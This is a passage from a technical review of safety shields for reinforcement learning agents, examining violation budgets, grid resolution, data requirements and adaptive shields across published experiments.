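A cap that starts afresh at each step doesn't limit the risk of a run, however exact the probabilities are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace it with a violation budget. The designer sets a limit $p$ on the probability that a run ever violates the safety property, and the shield starts with this budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a new budget to every state that might come next. Two rules apply:

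- No state may receive a smaller budget than the worst-case risk that remains there if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1.
- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst probabilities the model permits, may not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the limit on accident risk is 10%, and in every state the agent can choose between a harmless action and a profitable one with an accident risk between 1% and 5%. In the worst case, the first profitable action uses up 5% of risk. The remaining 5% is spread over the 95% of cases without an accident, which gives them a risk budget of 5.3%. After the second profitable action, the budget is 0.3%. The third time, the agent must randomize between the two actions and may choose the profitable one with a probability of only about 5.5%.

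If the shield used the true risk of 2%, the agent could take the profitable action five times within its budget. The wide interval therefore blocks three of those five uses. An ordinary cap of 10% would allow the profitable action at every step, because the agent could always choose the harmless action afterwards, but the worst-case risk after ten steps would be 40%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call earlier interval shields "sound but overly conservative". They refer to *Learning-Based Shielding*, whose shield they describe as a list of allowed actions for each state. Such a list has to be safe for every combination of allowed actions. Suppose two rooms each have a shortcut with a 5% risk, and the limit for the run is 8%. Taking both shortcuts has a 9.75% risk, so the list can include only one of them. A shield that tracks a risk budget lets the agent take either shortcut, and an agent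 that takes the first may still take the second with a probability of about 63%. The criticism rests on this kind of reasoning, because the experiments don't include the earlier shield.

### What the theorems require of merged states

The soundness theorem covers only abstractions in which merged states have the same safety labels, the same available actions and, for each action, the same set of possible transition probabilities between abstract states. A designer may not merge a state whose accident risk is exactly 1% with one whose risk is exactly 5%. These conditions rule out the merging error, and with it the danger of pooling data.

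A designer can still meet this condition by giving both states the interval from 1% to 5%. The shield is then sound for both, since each true risk lies within the interval. But the theorem that the shield allows nearly the best safe policy applies to this widened model, where the agent must be safe even if the risk is 5% in both states. In the real environment, the shield may block safe actions in the state with the 1% risk.

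The optimality theorem also requires each abstract history to correspond to a single real one, as the first section explained. In addition, the safest policy must have a worst-case risk strictly below the limit, so that some budget is left over. Under these conditions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound how much return the agent loses because of imperfect data. If returns lie between $-B$ and $B$, and the shield computes worst-case risks exactly, the loss is at most

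$$2B \cdot \frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}.$$

Here, $\eta$ is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any others the model permits, $H$ bounds the expected number of steps until the outcome of the run is settled, and $\kappa$ is the safety margin that the safest policy leaves.

The bound goes to zero as the data improve, but slowly. With $H = 10$ and a margin of 5 percentage points, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of two thirds of the largest possible loss. Reducing the bound to one sixth of that loss requires an error of 0.001, which takes about 2.6 million samples for a single transition by Hoeffding's inequality. The theorem therefore shows that the shield eventually stops blocking useful behaviour, but not that it does so with a realistic amount of data.

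### Return and safety as the samples increase

The experimental results are more encouraging. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used six tasks: two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game. For every action in every state of the shield's model, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared four shields: one that was given the true probabilities, one that treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two that used intervals, only one of which was told which transitions exist.

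With few samples, the interval shields were safer than necessary and had lower returns. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the intervals at the smallest sample sizes were so wide that no shield could satisfy the safety requirement, even though the requirement allowed a 50% chance of meeting the ghost. With more samples, the interval shields' returns approached those of the shield that knew the true probabilities. The shield based on observed frequencies often had higher returns with little data, but it frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The paper plots the returns but doesn't list them, so the gains at each sample size can only be estimated roughly.

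The measured safety rates are weak evidence on their own. Each result averages three training runs evaluated on 15 episodes each, or 45 episodes in total. Even if all 45 were safe, the 95% lower bound on the safety rate would be 93.6%, which is below the 95% that the ordinary Pac-Man task requires. The case for safety therefore rests mainly on the theorem.

The experiments also show only the effect of sampling error. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins on the map, and the shield for one of the streaming tasks ignores how full the buffer is. Neither variable affects safety, so leaving it out does not widen the intervals. If an abstraction merged states with different risks, its intervals would keep some width however many samples were collected.

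The data requirements are high even without merging error. The Pac-Man shield has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples per state means more than 92 million simulated moves for each action. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any of these states, which a robot learning in the real world doesn't have.

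## What has been measured as the grid is refined

If the transitions are exact, halving the cell width produces a shield that allows at least as many actions as before. Only an experiment can show how many more it allows. Shielding papers measure this in several ways, and each can make a shield look better or worse than it is.

### How to count what a shield allows

The simplest measure is the share of safe cells, the fraction of grid cells that survive the elimination procedure. It does not show how many actions remain in a surviving cell. The moving point on the interval $[0,4)$, here started at $x = 2$, shows the difference.

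| Cell width | Safe cells | Safe moves allowed | Start state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 0% | rejected |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 56% | accepted |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 83% | accepted |
| 0.5 | 8 of 8 | 97% | accepted |

At width 2, every cell is safe, but the shield still blocks almost half of the safe moves. Counting only safe cells would give no reason to refine the grid further.

The share of safe cells also depends on what the grid covers. In the bouncing-ball grid for Uppaal Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues list 1.43 million cells, half of which represent a ball that has already stopped. Those cells are unsafe by definition, so the share cannot exceed 50% at any cell width. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) reports a related figure, the percentage of initial states that its algorithm prunes. The paper uses it mainly to explain computing time, since its iterative method was faster than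 a direct one when it pruned many states. The figure would be an ambiguous measure of permissiveness, because a pruned state may be dangerous or only look dangerous in the model.

A better measure compares allowed pairs of state and action with those of a reference shield computed on a much finer grid. With $\sigma_w$ for the shield at cell width $w$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the share is

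$$\frac{\sum_a \text{vol}\{s : a \in \sigma_w(s) \cap \sigma_{\text{ref}}(s)\}}{\sum_a \text{vol}\{s : a \in \sigma_{\text{ref}}(s)\}},$$

where vol is the length, area or volume of a set of states. The intersection keeps a shield from earning credit for actions that the reference blocks. Such actions can appear when the two grids are not nested or when a model has missing arrows.

This share weights all states equally, including those the agent never visits. A coarse shield that blocks one narrow passage therefore loses only a tiny share of pairs, even if that passage is the only way to the goal. The reference may also be wrong, because a fine grid with sampled transitions can allow dangerous actions.

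Researchers seldom compute the share of safe actions that a shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) compared shields on ordinary and transformed grids, choosing the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the shields looked alike. They add that neither shield in a pair is more permissive than the other. Heck and colleagues compare shields by the set of policies each leaves unchanged. This avoids weighting states, but it cannot rank every pair of shields. In their example, the probability of harm may not exceed 50%, and two states each offer a risky action. A shield can leave unchanged a policy that takes the risk in one state or a policy that takes it in the other, but not both. Two shields that differ in this choice cannot be ranked, because neither one's set of unchanged policies contains the other's.

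Many experiments report only whether the shield accepts the start state. A usable shield must at least do this, because the safety guarantee covers only runs that begin in a safe cell. But this result doesn't show how far the agent can get from the start, or whether the shield accepts other cells when it rejects the start state.

The number of interventions, meaning how often a post-shield overrules a trained agent, depends on the agent as much as on the shield. An agent that has learned to stay away from danger triggers few interventions even under a very strict shield. The number also depends on the rule for replacing a blocked action. In the cruise-control experiment in their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues changed only this rule, so the shield allowed the same actions in every state. Choosing at random among the allowed actions gave 13.50 interventions and a cost of 11,371. Compared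 with that, minimizing interventions reduced them to 11.43 but raised the cost by 3.7%, while minimizing cost lowered it by 5.3% but raised interventions to 17.43.

The designer ultimately cares about the trained agent's return, but the return depends on both the shield and the quality of the learning algorithm. It is also a poor measure of how many actions the shield blocked if the agent never needed those actions.

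### Where the start state becomes acceptable

The most systematic figures on cell width come from the same 2023 paper. Besides the bouncing ball, it varies the width on three control problems:

- In cruise control, a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. Either car can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down.
- A boost converter turns 10 volts into 15 by switching between storing energy in an inductor and releasing it. The output must stay within 0.5 volts of the target.
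- An oil pump keeps the volume in a tank between two limits while a consumer draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations. Once the pump is off, it has to stay off for two seconds.

The sampling method and the test with a random agent are the same as for the ball. None of the tests found an unsafe run.

| System | Cell width | Cells | Sample points per dimension | Computing time | Start state |
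|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | rejected |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | three runs, up to 4 | 13 min 16 s, 23 min 3 s, 35 min 55 s | accepted in all three |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | rejected |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2, 3, 4 | 32 min 15 s, 1 h 37 min, 5 h 23 min | accepted in all three |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | accepted |
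| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3, 4 | 1 min 50 s, 3 min 30 s | rejected in both |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2, 3, 4 | 3 min 43 s, 8 min 59 s, 18 min 11 s | accepted in all three |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2, 3, 4 | 15 min 48 s, 38 min 26 s, 1 h 19 min | accepted in all three |

For cruise control and the oil pump, halving the cell width turned a useless shield, which rejected the start state, into a usable one. The rejections are firmer evidence than the usable results because sampling can only miss transitions, so a model with all its transitions would also reject the start state at those widths. For the same reason, one run with two sample points per dimension was enough for the coarse grids.

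The theorem on nested refinement extends the rejections to coarser grids. Cells begin at multiples of the width, so a grid of width 1 splits every cell of a grid of width 2. If the exact shield at width 2 accepted the start state, the one at width 1 would too, but it doesn't. For cruise control, the exact shield must therefore also reject the start state at widths 2, 3 and every larger whole number. For the oil pump, the same holds at widths 0.4, 0.6 and so on, if the designer leaves the other variables unchanged.

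A finding that a shield exists is less certain, because sampling another point might add a transition that eliminates the shield. At width 0.5 for cruise control and 0.1 for the oil pump, the result stayed the same as the number of sample points increased, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of points.

The experiment shows that cruise control fails at a grid width of 1 and works at 0.5. It does not establish a sharp limit between the two widths. Grids of width 0.7 and 0.6 are not nested, so either one could accept the start state while the other rejects it.

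### A coarse shield that existed by accident

The converter result at width 0.05 seems to contradict the earlier findings on coarse grids. With two sample points per dimension, the computation took 41 seconds and produced a shield that accepted the start state and passed the safety test, but with three or four points, the shield on the same grid rejected the start state.

The cause is the sampling. At least if the points are placed as in Uppaal Coshy, two points per dimension cover only the ends of each side of a cell. Three points add the middle, so the model keeps every old arrow and the new simulations can only add more. Some of the new arrows must have led to cells that the elimination procedure had already discarded, which blocked actions and removed more cells until the start state was lost. The four-point model also contains every arrow of the two-point model, because its points include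 the ends.

So coarse grids block safe actions for the converter too. The exact shield at width 0.05 rejects the start state, and the 41-second shield existed only because its model left out transitions that the real converter can make.

The clean safety test is harder to interpret. The missing transitions may matter only because the cells are coarse: they enter a discarded cell but land in its harmless part. Leaving them out would then correct some of the grid's excess caution by luck. Brorholt and colleagues make the related observation that a model built on an abstraction is often robust to small errors in its transitions. Alternatively, the danger may have been real but too rare for a random agent to encounter. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and on the bouncing ball, also sampling only two points per dimension on the coarser grid did produce an unsafe run.

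Before trusting a coarse grid, a designer can catch this kind of accident by adding sample points while keeping the width fixed. If the shield then shrinks sharply, the grid is too coarse, even if the first version performed well.

With a single sample per cell, coarser grids can allow more actions than finer ones. This happens in the moving-point example when only the centre of each cell is simulated. At widths 4, 2 and 1, every centre stays inside the interval after either move, so the shield allows every move from every point, including moves that leave the interval. At width 0.5, the centres of the two end cells do leave it, and the shield begins to block moves. A plot of the number of allowed actions would show that the coarse grids are more permissive, but not that this is because their shields fail to block unsafe moves.

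In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) builds a shield for an aircraft whose state is its altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The grid has about 10,000 cells, which is only about ten intervals per variable if each variable has the same number. The agent chooses among 20 combinations of angle of attack and throttle, and the shield leaves between 1 and 20 of them in each surviving cell. For each cell and action, the method simulates one step from one representative state.

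Rastgoftar says the result guarantees that the aircraft stays within the feasible set. The guarantee holds for the abstract model, where each action has one outcome, but it does not carry over to the other states in a cell. The survival of many cells also does not show that ten divisions per variable are enough, because the opponent in the game has no choices when each action has only one outcome. The paper uses a single resolution and does not report how many cells or actions the shield removed.

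### Four hundred cells against nine hundred

Of the examples of a threshold, the cart-pole problem takes the least computation. A 20 by 20 grid over the pole's angle and angular velocity left no safe cell. On a 30 by 30 grid, Brorholt and colleagues (2024) computed a usable shield in about half a second.

The theorem on nested refinement did not guarantee this improvement, because the two grids are not nested. A rough calculation suggests why it happened anyway. The controller pushes the cart left or right with 10 newtons and can change direction every 0.02 seconds. When the pole is upright, one push changes its angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. At the edge of the permitted range, where gravity works against the push, the change is about 0.22.

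If the grid covers angular velocities from −3 to 3, its velocity cells are 0.3 wide with 20 cells per axis and 0.2 wide with 30. On the coarser grid, a push can leave the pole in the same velocity cell, and the opponent can choose that outcome repeatedly while the pole keeps falling. On the finer grid, every push moves the pole to another cell. The range is an assumption, but it can't be far off, since the middle of the safe region reaches about 2.3 at the largest permitted angles.

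The 900-cell grid is much smaller than the 520,000-cell grid that the same paper uses for the bouncing ball, although both have two dimensions. The number of cells a shield needs to be usable can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred between systems of the same dimension, so a designer cannot reuse a cell count from one problem in another.

Even for one system, the number of cells alone doesn't determine whether a grid yields a working shield. The Uppaal Coshy version of the converter has 136,800 cells, fewer than half as many as the width-0.05 grid that rejected the start state. Using three sample points per dimension and 20 repetitions for each, Brorholt and colleagues obtained a shield with no unsafe run in 10,000 tests. Coshy lets the user choose a separate width for each variable, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the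 two grids may cover different ranges and Coshy's random draws could again have missed some transitions.

### What each refinement costs

The number of cells in a grid follows directly from its dimensions. If variable $i$ has a range of length $L_i$ and cells of width $w_i$, the grid has

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{L_i}{w_i}$$

cells. With the same width $w$ for all $d$ variables, $N$ grows as $(1/w)^d$. In the Coshy grid for the ball, velocities from −13 to 13 and heights from 0 to 11, both with cells 0.02 wide, give 1,300 and 550 divisions. Doubling for the two conditions of the ball, in the air or stopped, gives the 1.43 million cells mentioned above.

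The law can be tested on the other systems by working backwards from the reported counts. If a change of width from $w_1$ to $w_2$ raises the number of cells from $N_1$ to $N_2$, the exponent is

$$d = \frac{\ln(N_2/N_1)}{\ln(w_1/w_2)}.$$

| System | Change in width | Growth in cells | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 to 0.5 | 7.9 times | 3.0 |
| Oil pump | 0.2 to 0.1 | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
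| Converter | 0.05 to 0.02 | 5.5 times | 1.9 |
| Converter | 0.02 to 0.01 | 4.1 times | 2.0 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 to 0.01 | 4.0 times | 2.0 |
| Cart-pole | 20 to 30 cells per side | 2.25 times | 2.0 |

The exponents are close to whole numbers, as the law predicts, and the deviations are small enough to come from rounding and partial cells at the edges of a grid. The exponents for the oil pump and the converter look too low at first. Brorholt and colleagues describe the oil pump as the model with the most dimensions, yet its count grows as if there were two. They draw the converter's shield for one particular output resistance, so that model also has a variable besides voltage and current. The extra variables probably take a fixed number of values, and the grid becomes finer only along the other two.

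The unrefined variables still add computing time, because the method simulates from several points in every sampled dimension. For the oil pump at width 0.1, going from two points to four increased the computing time tenfold, from 32 minutes to more than five hours.

Computing time sometimes grows faster than the number of cells. For the converter, the step from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplied the cells by 4.1 and the time by about 4.3. For the oil pump with two points, 3.9 times as many cells took about ten times as long, and the increase for the ball was similar. The cause is unclear because the paper doesn't report how the time divides between simulating and solving the game. More elimination passes on the finer grid or slower memory access could explain it.

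Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do separate the two stages. Their robot moves and turns on a plane and sees obstacles only within a small square around itself. Before the robot starts, the method computes one shield for each square of the floor that an obstacle might occupy. It then combines the relevant shields as obstacles come into view.

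The advance computation was timed on three grids. The coarsest has cells 0.10 wide in both floor directions and 0.30 radians wide in heading, and the finest has cells of 0.06 and 0.20. Between these two, the number of cells should grow by a factor of $(0.10/0.06)^2 \times (0.30/0.20) \approx 4.2$. The time to build the model grew by a factor of 4.4, from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 9 minutes 35 seconds. The time to compute the shields grew by a factor of 9.4, from 1 minute to 9 minutes 25 seconds. Most of the extra growth comes from the number of shields, because the finest grid has 2.8 times as many floor squares. A simple estimate is therefore $4.2 \times 2.8 \approx 11.6$, somewhat more than the measured 9.4.

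An ordinary computer can handle grids refined in two or three dimensions. For cruise control, each halving of the grid size multiplies the number of cells by 8. Halving it again to 0.25 would produce about 12 million cells and take perhaps five hours with the largest number of sample points. In six dimensions, each halving multiplies the number of cells by 64, and dividing each variable into 100 parts produces a trillion cells.

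### Thresholds instead of a curve

A plot of permissiveness against cell width would show a designer how much a finer grid helps, but recent work on grid shields reports only the ends of that curve. In the paper on Uppaal Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues state that a coarser grid gives the bouncing ball a less permissive shield or an empty one, but they don't measure how much less permissive. Corsi and colleagues write that narrower cells would improve permissiveness but require more computation. They report only times for their three grids, on the grounds that the permissiveness of every shield follows from the construction. That is true of each shield relative to its own grid, but a designer can't tell from it how many safe actions the robot regains when the cells shrink from 0.10 to 0.06.

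Some work tracks how permissive shields are as something other than grid resolution changes. Brorholt and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on adaptive shields, study how a shield becomes less conservative as the agent collects data, while the state space stays the same. Heck and colleagues build shields step by step from recorded histories and prove that the shields approach a point where allowing any further policy would break the safety limit.

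The evidence on cell width for shields therefore consists of thresholds at which a shield becomes usable. These lie between widths of 1 and 0.5 for cruise control, 0.2 and 0.1 for the oil pump, and 0.05 and 0.02 for the converter, and between 20 and 30 cells per side for the cart-pole. The loss of safe actions can be total on one grid and tolerable on the next, but the thresholds don't show how many safe actions a shield still blocks just after it becomes usable. That figure was 44% in the moving-point example, and nothing suggests that it is typical. Controller design on finite abstractions is a much larger field than shielding, and a curve of blocked safe actions against cell width may well exist there.

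Computing time doesn't explain the gap. For the cart-pole, a designer could halve the cell width of the 30 by 30 grid three times. The grids would stay nested, and the last would be 240 by 240, or 57,600 cells. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of cells, that grid would take about half a minute. Its shield could serve as the reference for the other three, provided the designer raises the number of sample points on each grid until the shield stops changing.

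## When a coarse shield makes the task impossible to learn

Once a shield accepts the start state, training can begin, but the agent may still have no way to earn a reward. Blocking safe actions can prevent the agent from learning in four ways, each needing a different fix.

If a shield is empty, no cell is safe and no episode can begin. The shields for the oscillator, the cart-pole on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and the ball described by its energy and height were all empty. Changing the reward or learning algorithm doesn't help, so the designer has to change the model.

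A shield may also classify the start state as unsafe but other cells as safe. The designer can then sometimes move the start into a safe cell, for example by filling an oil tank to a middle level before the controller takes over.

In other cases the shield accepts the start state but cuts the agent off from the goal, so the agent moves safely forever without reaching the reward. This is harder to notice because the elimination procedure doesn't take rewards into account. A designer who sees a low return may blame the learning algorithm.

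Finally, a designer may recompute the shield from the agent's own experience. But the shield can block the actions that would supply the data needed to correct it, in which case it stays too strict however long the agent trains.

A fallback rule or the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues prevents the first two failures because it always leaves the agent at least one action. But the least risky action may lead away from the goal or back to familiar states, so the other two failures can still occur.

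### A goal beyond the last permitted step

The point moving along $[0,4)$ in steps of 0.4 shows how a shield can make a goal unreachable. The point starts at 0.2 and earns a reward of 1 on reaching any position of at least 3.5. Without a shield, it can reach 3.8 in nine moves to the right, all of which are actually safe.

| Cell width | Safe moves allowed | What the agent can do from 0.2 | Goal |
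|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | moves right to 2.2, then alternates between 1.8 and 2.2 | never reached |
| 1 | 83% | gets no farther than 3.0 | never reached |
| 0.5 | 97% | reaches 3.8 after nine moves | reached |

At width 2, the shield leaves only one move in every state, so the agent has no choices. At width 1, the agent can move through most of the interval, but at 3.0 the shield blocks the next move to the right. A different start would not help. The agent can move right only from positions below 3, so it stays below 3.4 unless it starts beyond that point.

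Under either of these shields, every permitted policy gets zero reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from, however many episodes it trains for.

The share of safe moves a shield allows is a poor guide to whether the agent can learn the task. A shield that allows only moves to the right below 3.5 and only moves to the left from 3.5 upwards is sound, and it lets the agent reach the goal in nine moves. It allows 4 of the 7.2 units of safe moves, or 56%, the same share as the grid of width 2. The grid of width 1 allows 83% but makes the task impossible.

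The location of the blocked moves matters more than their number. At width 1, the shield wrongly blocks moves to the right between 3.0 and 3.6. These are only 8% of all safe moves, but every route to the goal needs one of them. The shield also wrongly blocks moves to the left between 0.4 and 1.0, but this does not hurt this agent.

A designer can check whether the shield cuts off the goal by searching the permitted arrows for a path from the start cell to a cell that contains part of the goal. If no path exists, the agent cannot reach the goal, because the model includes every real move. But a path does not guarantee that the agent can reach the goal. At width 1, the search succeeds because the model has an arrow from $[2,3)$ to $[3,4)$, which contains the goal, yet no real run from 0.2 gets past 3.0. Simulating a random agent under the shield and recording how far it gets would reveal the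 problem here, but on larger tasks a random agent may miss a goal that a trained one could reach.

### Returns with and without a shield

In realistic tasks, a shield that cuts off some goals may lower the return without reducing it to zero. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) trained agents without a shield, with a shield on a grid in the original coordinates, and with a shield on a grid in transformed coordinates that fit the motion better. The transformed coordinates are the satellite's angle and distance from the centre, the ball's energy and velocity, and the pole's angle and a corrected angular velocity.

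The satellite earns a reward whenever it touches a disc-shaped destination, which then reappears at a random position. It must avoid several obstacles and stay within distance 2 of the centre. The ball player gets a penalty for each hit, and the cart-pole agent gets a penalty of 1 whenever the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from its starting point. The table gives the returns over 1,000 runs of each trained agent.

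| Task | Agent learns in | No shield | Shield in original coordinates | Shield in transformed coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | original coordinates | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Satellite | transformed coordinates | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | original coordinates | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Bouncing ball | transformed coordinates | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
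| Cart-pole (lower is better) | original coordinates | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Cart-pole | transformed coordinates | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On the satellite, the agent's return was 30% lower with the shield in the original coordinates than with no shield, although that shield's grid has more than six times as many cells as the transformed one. This is probably because the shield wrongly marks a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe. If a destination appears in that area and stays there, the agent cannot collect it, and no new destination appears until it does, so the agent could get no more reward for the rest of the run.

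The unshielded return of 1.123 doesn't come from a safe agent. The paper doesn't report how often the unshielded satellite hit an obstacle, but it does show a randomly acting satellite flying through several obstacles and continuing on its way. An unshielded agent may therefore be able to take shortcuts that the task forbids. In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues found that unshielded agents with small penalties for accidents had the lowest costs but violated the safety property.

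The transformed shield is a better baseline because it shows that a shielded agent could earn 1.499. With the shield in the original coordinates, the agent earned just over half of that.

The unshielded agent earned 1.123, and the agent with the transformed shield earned 1.499. This gap must come from learning, because every policy the shield permits is also open to the unshielded agent, which did not find one that earned 1.499 in the training it had. The shield helped by removing bad options from the search, and this benefit can outweigh the loss of some good options.

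The results for the other tasks are weaker. According to the paper, the transformed shield gave the best result whichever coordinates the agent learned in. For the ball, its lead over no shield is 8% in one case and less than 0.1% in the other. For the cart-pole, all three agents that learned in transformed coordinates scored 0.000. The cart-pole score also doesn't measure whether the pole fell, which the shield is meant to prevent.

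The paper describes training one agent for each combination, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. The satellite's loss under the original-coordinate shield falls from 30% to 3% when the agent learns in transformed coordinates.

The comparison also doesn't show that more permissive shields lead to higher returns, because neither shield in a pair is more permissive than the other. The returns depend on which of the blocked actions the task requires.

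### A shield that learns from the agent it restricts

The shields in these experiments stayed fixed during training. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues published an adaptive method in which the agent and its shield improve together. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. Training proceeds in a loop:

1. The agent plays a number of episodes, by default 1,000, while the program counts how often each action leads to each next state.
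2. The program estimates the transition probabilities from these counts, and PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities in such models, uses them to compute a new shield.
3. The agent continues training under the new shield.

The shield allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

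The paper compares three ways to estimate the probabilities. To see how they differ, suppose an action either succeeds or causes an accident, and the agent has tried it $N$ times without an accident.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimator produces a single number for the accident probability. With the paper's setting, it adds nine invented observations of each possible outcome to the real ones, so the estimate after $N$ tries without an accident is $9/(N+18)$. It starts at 50% and falls to 5% after 162 tries.

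The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator puts a Hoeffding interval around the estimate, wide enough that all intervals in the model hold at once with 90% confidence. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, the upper bound for this action would fall to 5% only after about 2,000 tries.

The LUI estimator (linearly updating intervals) starts with an interval for each probability and treats it as if it rested on 5 to 10 earlier observations. It uses 10 when new data fit the interval and 5 when they contradict it, so contradictory data change the interval faster. If the starting interval runs from 0% to 100%, the upper bound after $N$ clean tries is $10/(N+10)$, which reaches 5% after 190 tries. LUI is fast, but it gives no statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data.

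These counts cover a single step. A shield that looks 100 steps ahead needs much more data before it accepts a long route through uncertain states.

The designer can build a robust (pessimistic) or optimistic shield with either interval estimator. The paper uses the robust LUI shield by default.

A robust shield blocks an action that the agent has never tried, because the action's interval is very wide and its worst-case risk is therefore high. While the action is blocked, the agent collects no data on it, so the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it. Brorholt and colleagues observed this in practice and explain that the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the model has too little data about.

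The remedy lets the agent occasionally ignore the shield. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. That means an average of five random picks in a 100-step episode.

Without this exception, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some tasks, but the agent missed better ones in the antlion and gravity tasks. In the antlion task, an ant must get past a predator that it may slip towards. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

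The estimator also affected exploration. In one training run of 10,000 episodes on the antlion task, the agents with robust interval shields reached the goal along narrow paths. The agent with the MAP shield hardly left the area around its starting point. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities moved much more freely.

### How much the unknown probabilities cost

The loss of return is clearest in the gravity task. The unshielded agent earned a return of 30.35, but 99.2% of its final policy's episodes were unsafe, despite a penalty for accidents during training. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Without those probabilities, the default adaptive shield was about as safe, with about 4% of episodes unsafe, but the agent earned 8.27, which is 58% less.

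A shorter horizon recovers much of that return but reduces safety. The table gives the adaptive shield's results at several horizons, each averaged over 100 training runs.

| Horizon in steps | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a horizon of 50 steps, the agent earned almost as much reward as with the true probabilities, but nearly three times as many episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 200, it was safer than with the true probabilities and a horizon of 100, but it earned almost no reward. No adaptive setting in the table matches the shield with the true probabilities on both reward and safety.

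In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. At every horizon up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. At horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and earned 5.12 without accidents.

The effect of the update interval also differed by task. In the aircraft task, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In the sinkholes task, it heads for goals of different value while avoiding holes. Each cell of the next table gives the return and the share of unsafe episodes.

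| Episodes between updates | Gravity | Antlion | Sinkholes | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −2.32, 0.0% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | 14.94, 12.9% |
| 500 | 2.95, 1.9% | −10.46, 11.0% | 84.78, 4.1% | 14.99, 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.27, 3.9% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 14.89, 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 11.02, 3.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 54.40, 3.6% | 14.81, 7.8% |
| 2,000 | 12.92, 8.2% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 14.72, 7.0% |

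More frequent updates give the shield newer data, but they made the final policy less safe in both the aircraft and antlion tasks. The return hardly changed in the aircraft task and fell in the antlion task.

The first shield probably explains much of this. Before any data arrive, almost every action looks equally dangerous, so the shield uses its fallback rule. That rule allows every action whose risk is close to the lowest, so it probably blocks very little. The first update ends this fairly free exploration. If it comes after 250 episodes, the shield relies on a few routes that the agent happened to try and favours them over routes with less data.

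This explanation fits the paper's account of the aircraft task, in which the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route while optimistic shields let it explore alternatives. It doesn't fit the sinkholes task, where frequent updates gave the highest returns. The paper doesn't recommend a single update interval for all tasks.

### The case for exploring and the case for caution

Brorholt and colleagues set three aims: a final policy that is safe enough, a high return and few accidents during training. They note that the third conflicts with the other two. Some actions look dangerous only because the agent has never tried them, and one of these may lead to a safer or faster route.

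Jansen and colleagues argue that accepting small risks early may allow efficient exploration and limit the risk in the long run. To allow for this, their shield has a strictness setting that the designer can change during training. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, go further and begin with a shield that allows everything, so the agent has no protection in the first round. Their program learns a model from the agent's recorded runs, computes a shield from it and repeats both steps as more runs accumulate. Tappler and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out violations during exploration without knowing the dynamics that matter for safety.

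A strict shield is easiest to justify when accidents during training do real damage, as with a physical robot. It also doesn't always ruin learning. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained an agent to play a version of the game Snake against an opponent. A strict shield kept the agent from eating apples, its main source of reward, whenever there was a slight risk of a collision. All the shielded agents still learned better than the unshielded one.

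Some of those agents also received a negative reward for each action the shield blocked, without having to try it, and this improved learning. With a coarse shield, this penalty would teach the agent that some safe actions are bad. If a later update allowed those actions again, the agent would first have to unlearn this.

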